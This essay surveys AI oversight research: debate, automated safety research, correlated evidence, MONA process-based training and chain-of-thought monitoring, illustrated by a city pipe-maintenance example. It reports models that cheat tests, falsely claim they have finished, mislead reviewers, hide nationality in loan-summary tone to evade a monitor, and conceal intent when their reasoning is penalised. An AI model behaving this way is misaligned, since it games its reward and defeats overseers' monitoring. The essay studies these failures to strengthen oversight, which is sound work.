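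Skilled arguments can also exploit a judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) includes 196 written explanations from judges of debates in which one side used a biased argument. The judges sided with that debater in 121 cases (62%). Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, though there were few such cases. This is another reason to inspect physical evidence directly.

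The debaters in the experiments by Carro and Elasky had not been trained specifically to win debates. Such training might make them better at finding flaws or at fooling judges, and Carro and colleagues report evidence of both. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's ratings, but in another study debaters learned to exploit the judge.

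In these experiments, researchers already knew the right answers or could check them with a computer. They needed this to measure accuracy, but it leaves long-range predictions largely untested. Learning from a debate that an existing technology has been in use for decades corrects a belief about the past, whereas judging the pipe plan requires deciding how much weight to give uncertain evidence about the future.

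Researchers could test this with old plans whose results only they know. Published cases may not work because an AI may have read about the outcome during training. If its training data ends in 2026, a new eight-year forecast can't be checked until 2034. A city's unpublished maintenance records from 2010 would allow a test now, provided the debaters saw only what planners knew at the time.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

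Hopes for AI-assisted evaluation rest partly on the idea that people can recognise good work they couldn't have produced. Carlsmith applies this to AI safety research, arguing that anyone who thinks human researchers could eventually solve the problem by themselves must also think those researchers would recognise a solution. But he adds that people usually have some evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, and they may lack that evidence about an AI.

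Elasky's results provide some support. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge in one successful pairing, solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, while the stronger model solved 62.5%. A critic raised Flash's marking score by 14 points. But whether debate helped depended on whether the critic could check answers better than the judge. The difference between how well a critic could solve problems and how well it could check answers did not predict where debate would help.

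It is often easier to confirm a specific problem than to confirm that there are none. In the prime-number example, a factor is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but confirming that a whole range contains no factors may be practically impossible. Similarly, an engineer reviewing the pipe plan can quickly confirm that a forecast uses records from dry soil. To confirm that the plan contains no serious mistake, the engineer would have to check everything that could go wrong, including things nobody has thought of.

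AI assistance works best when a strong critic finds a specific flaw. A critic's failure to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four kinds of oversight game, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Tasks on which human judgement is flawed

Developers increasingly want AI systems to do AI safety research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps people decide whether the next is safe to deploy. They argue that this could end in disaster even if no AI is scheming or sabotaging the work.

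A task is crisp if experts agree on what counts as success and can verify it, as when they check a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, anybody can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

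At least two important tasks in safety research are of this sort. One is judging what proxies, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models, imply about the AI researchers want to deploy. Researchers use these proxies because they can't give a powerful AI a real chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. Another task is combining many uncertain results into a single estimate of risk.

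This makes safety research a case of delayed feedback. A mistaken safety assessment looks like a sound one until developers act on it and the AI does harm. Scientists in other fields make similar mistakes, but usually without serious consequences. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. The delay did little harm because nobody's safety depended on whether the theory was right. If developers deploy a dangerous AI because of a bad assessment, they might discover the mistake only through a catastrophe.

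Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to find than errors in human research. Training an AI on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they overlook. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an AI that designs a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers may not be in the habit of checking for this.

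AI systems also produce so much research that reviewers may have to rush, and the connections between results become harder to follow. Copies of one AI are more likely to share a mistake than a varied group of people are. Finally, some arguments about very advanced AI may depend on concepts that people can't understand at all.

These reasons are not equally strong. More money and time would ease the problem of volume, and a second reviewer who knows about the file-name mistake can easily catch it. The first reason is more serious because it follows directly from how training on approval works. Bowkis and colleagues also cite errors that developers had measured. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. These figures show that models make false claims under pressure, but not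 that reviewers would miss them, since people can still catch many such errors.

### Five studies with the same flaw

Combining evidence can go wrong even if every study is sound on its own. Suppose five AI-written studies all conclude that the pipe plan is safe. Before reading them, the city thinks there is a 20% chance that the plan is harmful. Each study would wrongly find a harmful plan safe 10% of the time and would always find a safe plan safe.

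If the studies' errors are independent, all five will miss only 1 in 100,000 harmful plans. A plan that receives five favourable reports then has about a 1 in 400,000 chance of being harmful.

Now suppose that all five used the same dry-soil records, and that if the plan is harmful, there is a 5% chance that those records hide the harm from every study. The chance that the plan is harmful is then

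(0.20 × 0.05)/(0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 1.2%,

or about 1 in 80. Treating the studies as independent makes the plan look about 5,000 times safer than it is. A hundred more studies based on the same records would barely change the true figure. One study of joints from the city's own soil, with the same 10% chance of missing a harmful plan, would reduce it to about 1 in 800.

The city can make this correction only if it knows that the studies use the same records. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example of ten papers that rely on the same theory of how an AI behaves. Other connections may be harder to spot, such as a bias that every copy of an AI acquired from one reward model.

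Adding more AI judges may not help much. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models, found that its best judge was right 89.55% of the time and its best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing scalable oversight methods don't handle such connections satisfactorily. Irving co-wrote both their paper and the one on prover-estimator debate. In that protocol, the estimator can assign probabilities to combinations of subclaims, which accounts for shared errors within a small group. But the work required rises steeply with the number of subclaims, and a real safety assessment may draw on hundreds of results.

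### AI systems that do safety research

Recent work shows what AI agents can do as researchers when they have quick and reasonably reliable tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes to train a model on one processor.

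Several benchmarks measured each problem. For benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the leading method improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

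For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it on average.

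In another experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimised its data for the same audit, so the result doesn't show that the early version had become almost as safe as the released model in general.

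Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as a success. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

This is good evidence that AI can speed up work on problems people already know how to measure. It doesn't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument concerns problems that people can't measure reliably. Chen and colleagues cite that argument and acknowledge that their results may not extend to research on such problems. They add that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make safety research on them progress more slowly than capabilities research. Anthropic notes that nobody tested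 whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating safety research without disaster. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first is judged by whether a number goes up. The second resembles ordinary science, where experts interpret experiments and make new predictions. The third is conceptual research, such as judging an overall safety strategy, where people can mostly only think and argue. Much safety research is of the second kind, which people have a good record of evaluating in physics and biology. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to work out how to evaluate AI-written science.

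He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. Thousands of AI systems working as researchers could compare forms of debate, study how training carries over to new situations, and examine how models work internally. They would need to be only as good as the best human experts, so people wouldn't yet have to evaluate research far beyond their own level.

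This order is sensible because each tested method gives people a better basis for the next step. But experiments on oversight methods need known answers, and Carlsmith accepts that these are harder to get in conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first expert-level AI safety researchers won't require major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident, since somebody must still judge what the experiments imply about a new and more capable AI.

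### Whether good behaviour carries over

If people can't supervise a task directly, developers can train an AI on similar tasks that people can check and hope it also learns to do the original task well. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope it learns to design better ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can measure whether this has worked without a way to judge the new tests.

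Evidence from easier cases is encouraging. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes research in which strong models trained by weaker ones outperformed their supervisors on tasks with known answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to do this, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. The methods Chen's agents found carried over to a new benchmark when the agents had optimised several others, but not when they had optimised only one. This suggests that developers should train on varied tasks. But an automatic scorer could also mark the new benchmark, so the experiment didn't test whether the methods carry over from checkable to uncheckable work.

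*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for asking how many proxies an AI must learn from before it does well on proxies it hasn't seen. The answer depends on assumptions about how the proxies it has seen are related to the ones it hasn't. If developers train an AI to forecast repairs over one week, one month and one year, they still need a reason to believe that the damage in year eight has similar causes.

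In December 2022, Christiano discussed a related problem with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Christiano described a planning AI whose decisions people would rate with the help of a supervisor AI. Alfour imagined a supervisor that could reliably judge plans that reach one day ahead. In his scenario, the planner then learns to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that would cause harm in the distant future, and the supervisor fails to recognise the harm.

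Christiano asked why the planner would learn to see so far ahead while the supervisor didn't. In his scheme, they are parts of the same model and learn from the same data. The planner is rewarded for plans that people rate highly after receiving help, and the supervisor for accurate answers. If the planner learns to foresee distant effects by deduction or by linking many short predictions, the supervisor should be able to do the same. Alfour replied that an AI learning from complicated real-world tasks might develop methods that its training objective barely constrains. Christiano didn't think this explained why only the planner would benefit.

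Christiano's answer works well when the planner predicts the damage. But the pipe planner may not predict the bursts, and in that case giving the supervisor all of the planner's knowledge would not reveal them.

Christiano's own research focused on a different gap, in which the planner has implicit information about a consequence but the supervisor doesn't use it in its answers. Developers could reward the supervisor for accurate answers about next month's bursts, which they can soon check. For answers about year eight, they would have to hope that the supervisor had learned to report the information the model has, and not only to give answers that people can confirm within a month.

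## Rewarding the plan instead of its results

AI help can improve an evaluator's forecast, but the forecast may still be wrong, and developers will be tempted to correct it using later results. Process-based training rules this out: once an evaluator has scored a step or plan, nothing that happens afterward changes the score. Training therefore gives no advantage to an action whose benefit comes from distorting later results.

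Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this approach in Ought's 2022 essay. People already often trust work without having seen how similar work turned out. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it in space. For some tasks, such as thirty-year forecasts, there is no alternative because the results come too late to use in training.

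To train a system this way, developers have to split a long task into short ones that a person can judge separately. Suppose someone asks whether iron supplements would help them. A system could search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the unreliable ones and summarise the rest. An evaluator can score each step without waiting to see whether anyone's health improves.

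### Where the credit stops

Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Let s_i be the state of the world at step i, a_i the system's action, r the reward for a step, and T the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to choose the action that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j)], summed from j = i + 1 to T.

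MONA trains it to choose the action that maximises

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. In the ordinary objective, the sum passes credit from every later reward back to the current action. MONA replaces that sum with the evaluator's approval, r_A. Without this term, the system would learn to ignore the future. The evaluator's approval lets it learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the evaluator.

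Suppose the city's AI decides where to install flow meters and then which pipes to reline. The city scores its choice of pipes by how few leaks the meters detect.

| Meter placement | Engineer's approval | Later score for few detected leaks | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| On the oldest pipes | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| On the newest pipes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

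Ordinary training with no discounting favours putting meters on the newest pipes, where there are few leaks to detect, whereas MONA favours the oldest pipes. MONA works here as long as the engineer thinks meters are more useful on old pipes, even if they don't suspect a trick.

This is a multi-step reward hack, which Farquhar and colleagues define as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. Once the meters are in place, the AI can still earn a good score by neglecting every pipe without a meter.

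Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a system under ordinary training can gain by controlling any later state or reward, while under MONA it can gain only by controlling the immediate state and the reward for the current action. That reward includes the evaluator's approval, so the system still has an incentive to make the evaluator expect good results. The proof covers only incentives that come from the reward. A model might still pursue distant goals it picked up in some other way, or stumble on a multi-step exploit by accident.

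### Three experiments

The researchers built three small environments, each with a multi-step exploit, and used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA. The only difference was whether earlier steps received credit for later rewards.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An AI grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged got full marks. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but did much better on a separate set of good ones. This held across ten runs of each method.

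In the second environment, the model first summarised a loan application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned 1 point and the other earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

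The ordinarily trained model beat that limit without alerting the monitor by learning to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the model wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities in this way sharply reduced the ordinary model's reward but hardly affected the MONA model's, which stayed at about the level possible without using nationality.

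The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns a point per box, so it can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera, while MONA taught it to push in one box and stop. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA removed that behavior, so it can correct an exploit a system has already learned as well as keep a system from discovering one.

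These results show clearly that the mechanism works, but the researchers designed the environments to contain exploits, and the language model is long out of date. In the programming task, they told the model it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. They tried a fourth environment, in which two AI bidders could have earned more by taking turns to win auctions at low prices. The bidders tried various ways of colluding but never settled on one, even under ordinary training, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. The researchers blamed their training set-up for the bidders' failure to settle on a strategy.

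### Approval that depends on results

An evaluator could base approval on anything from a private forecast to the actual outcome. Farquhar and colleagues list six possibilities, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the city.

| How the engineer decides whether to approve a step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the job themselves | Rejects good steps that they couldn't follow up |
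| Predicts how useful the step will be if the AI continues | Misjudges the step |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a research team | The forecaster predicts a high score without saying that it comes from an exploit |
| Finishes the job in a simulator or in reality | The AI's step nudges the engineer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the AI finish the job in a simulator | The AI learns any exploit that works in the simulator |
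| Lets the AI finish the job in reality | The AI learns the same exploits as under ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second method. In a further test with the loan data, the researchers based approval on the decision a separate, unchanging model made after reading the summary. The trained model learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the other model towards the rewarded answer, and it again made hidden use of nationality.

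Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the simulated kind that Liang and colleagues used to make shopping advice more honest. Hindsight exposes false claims, while MONA keeps a system from learning to arrange a good-looking outcome over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues expect that, for systems far more capable than people, it will be safer to use foresight and find other ways to stop single-step deception. But foresight rewarded the lie in the shopping experiments, so their plan depends heavily on finding another way to stop such deception.

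The city can get some of the benefit of a simulator without using it to score the AI's plans. Before its engineers review anything from the AI, the city could simulate maintenance schedules the engineers wrote themselves, so that they learn how old joints might age. The AI can't influence those simulations, although any errors in them would still mislead the engineers.

Even when results play no part in training, a developer may use them to choose which planner to sell. If a company trains ten planners purely on approval, then sells the one whose cities report the lowest costs after three years, it has selected for late relining. Choosing one planner from ten is much weaker selection than thousands of training updates, but it favors the same behavior.

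### What approval does for the pipe plan

Approval works well for harms that are delayed but easy to see, such as the missing damp-proof layer or a pipe plan that openly stopped relining. A competent engineer would mark down either one on the first day, whereas training on results would reward it for years.

That protection requires only that the engineer's idea of good practice is sound, so they don't have to predict the number of bursts in year eight.

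The problem is harder when the engineer accepts the planner's figure for how fast old joints weaken. They will expect savings and no extra bursts, so they will approve the plan, and training with MONA will reinforce similar plans. MONA prevents harms that the AI would otherwise learn to cause through later rewards, but not harms that the evaluator misjudges when approving a plan.

MONA's effect also depends on how the city divides the work. If the AI submits an eight-year plan as one document, the whole plan is one step and MONA has no later steps to cut off. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step the largest unit that an evaluator can judge accurately. But the pipe plan's damage is visible only in the total, so smaller steps could make it easier to miss. The engineer would need to see the running total of postponed work with every request and score each new postponement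 in light of that total.

### Plans better than the evaluator can recognise

The main drawback of MONA is that a system won't learn a good plan if the evaluator can't see why it's good. In 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because human evaluators would have given it a low score. Training on results was safe for AlphaGo because the rules of Go define winning exactly.

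MONA can still do better than copying an expert. Suppose r_A equals the later reward expected if the expert took over after the current step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system that perfectly optimises the MONA objective then gets at least as much total reward as the expert. At each step it chooses the best action on the assumption that the expert will do the rest, whereas an imitator copies the expert's action. If r_A instead equals the later reward expected from the best possible continuation, MONA finds the best possible policy, but an evaluator who could supply such scores would hardly need the AI's judgement.

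MONA can miss good plans that the engineer couldn't carry out. Suppose a repair has two steps. The usual first step leads to a result worth 5. An odd first step leads to a result worth 10 if the AI follows it with a technique that only the AI knows, but only 2 if the engineer finishes the job. An engineer who scores the first step by what they could do next gives the odd step a 2, so MONA teaches the usual one. Outcome-based training would teach the odd step, but it would also do so if the 10 came from a faulty measurement and the repair was worthless. The city couldn't tell the difference from the score.

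The AI could explain its technique before the engineer scores the first step. That would recover some good plans, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that such explanations make single-step hacks more likely, because the AI is rewarded for persuading the engineer.

Nobody has measured this loss well. The MONA model scored lower in the programming task, but this was no real loss because its programs were better. In the loan task, MONA gave up only the forbidden use of nationality. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could test poor approval more directly by adding random errors to the approval. As the errors grew, the agent needed credit from more of the later steps to do the job well, but credit from too many steps brought back the camera trick. Even with large errors, some intermediate setting gave good results without the trick. But none of the three tasks contained an excellent plan that the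 evaluator would have failed to recognise, so they can't show how much MONA would lose where such plans exist.

In a later study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval of the original experiment with scores from simple learned classifiers. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an agent with perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original agents had trained for about a million. As Heath points out, an agent that can barely push a box has little opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about how safe the method is or how much performance it sacrifices.

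Heath's paper also gives the clearest figures for the difference between the two agents in the original experiment. The ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and the MONA agent did so in none. These figures come from data that the original researchers released, so they confirm the original result but are not a replication of it.

Rivals who train on results may therefore offer plans that are better, or that only look better for seven years, and customers will have trouble telling which. Ought saw a similar pressure within each developer. A team can build a system from parts that people understand, but training the whole system on any single measure will almost always improve that measure, and the parts then stop meaning what they used to. This happened in both image recognition and language processing. Ought hoped that a process-based system might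 reject changes that made it harder to understand. One reader doubted that the people maintaining it would keep such a rule under pressure for better results, and thought understandable parts were more likely to survive because companies can reuse them cheaply.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking before it did serious harm, and advised better monitoring first. Their judgement was reasonable for harms that appear quickly, but not for delayed ones.

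### When grading teaches a model to hide its reasons

If the evaluator scores how a system works as well as what it achieves, it seems natural to score the system's reasoning too. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes experiments in which a second model read these chains of thought. The first models often stated their intent plainly, writing things like "Let's hack" before they subverted a test, and the second model could flag this effectively.

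OpenAI then tried penalising these "bad thoughts" in training. Most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intentions. Suppose, for illustration, that cheating on a test earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.6 on average, and a grader deducts 0.8 whenever the model writes that it intends to cheat. Open cheating then earns only 0.2, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1, and a monitor can't detect it by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on chains of thought. If a company doesn't want users to read the raw version, a separate model can summarise it.

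The loan experiment suggests that a model can learn to conceal information even when it isn't penalized for stating it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinarily trained model still left nationality out and signalled it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think this was because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The reward for the later loan decision was enough to teach the hidden signal, which didn't develop when MONA kept that reward from being applied to the summary.

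OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offers some reassuring evidence that models can't easily control what they write in their reasoning, which makes them easier to monitor. But training can change what a model writes without the model trying to hide anything, and later models may have more control.

Developers can also grade reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of how automated graders saw chains of thought during some of its recent models' training. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. So limited accidental grading may do little damage, which fits OpenAI's original warning about strong pressure.

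On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out what it calls initial guidelines. They include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also ask developers to adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test. The penalty then applies to what the model does, not to what it writes beforehand. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described checks during training and before release on how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

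None of this rules out approving plans, because a plan is used differently from a chain of thought. Crews will act on the sections, dates and forecasts listed in the pipe plan. If the plan gives a false inspection date, an engineer can check the record, and if it leaves out a section of pipe, nobody will reline that section. A chain of thought doesn't bind the AI to any action, so the AI can drop an incriminating sentence from it and still postpone the same pipes.

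Ought's version of process-based training is a borderline case, because it supervises reasoning steps directly. But in the iron supplement example, each step produces something that a person can check and the next step uses, such as a list of studies, so scoring that list is closer to scoring a plan. The loan summaries were also working documents of this kind, and they still carried a hidden signal when training rewarded the later decision. This gives developers who score such documents another reason to prevent rewards for later steps from influencing how the model writes them.

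For the city, this means that graders score the plan without seeing the planner's private reasoning, and a separate monitor reads that reasoning. The separation may be imperfect, since the same model writes both, and learning to write reassuring plans could change its written reasoning too. But if the planner writes in its first year that the old joints will probably fail after year seven, the monitor can alert an engineer long before any pipe bursts. The monitor will miss the problem if the planner believes its own dry-soil figure, because the reasoning won't mention that the joints are likely to fail.
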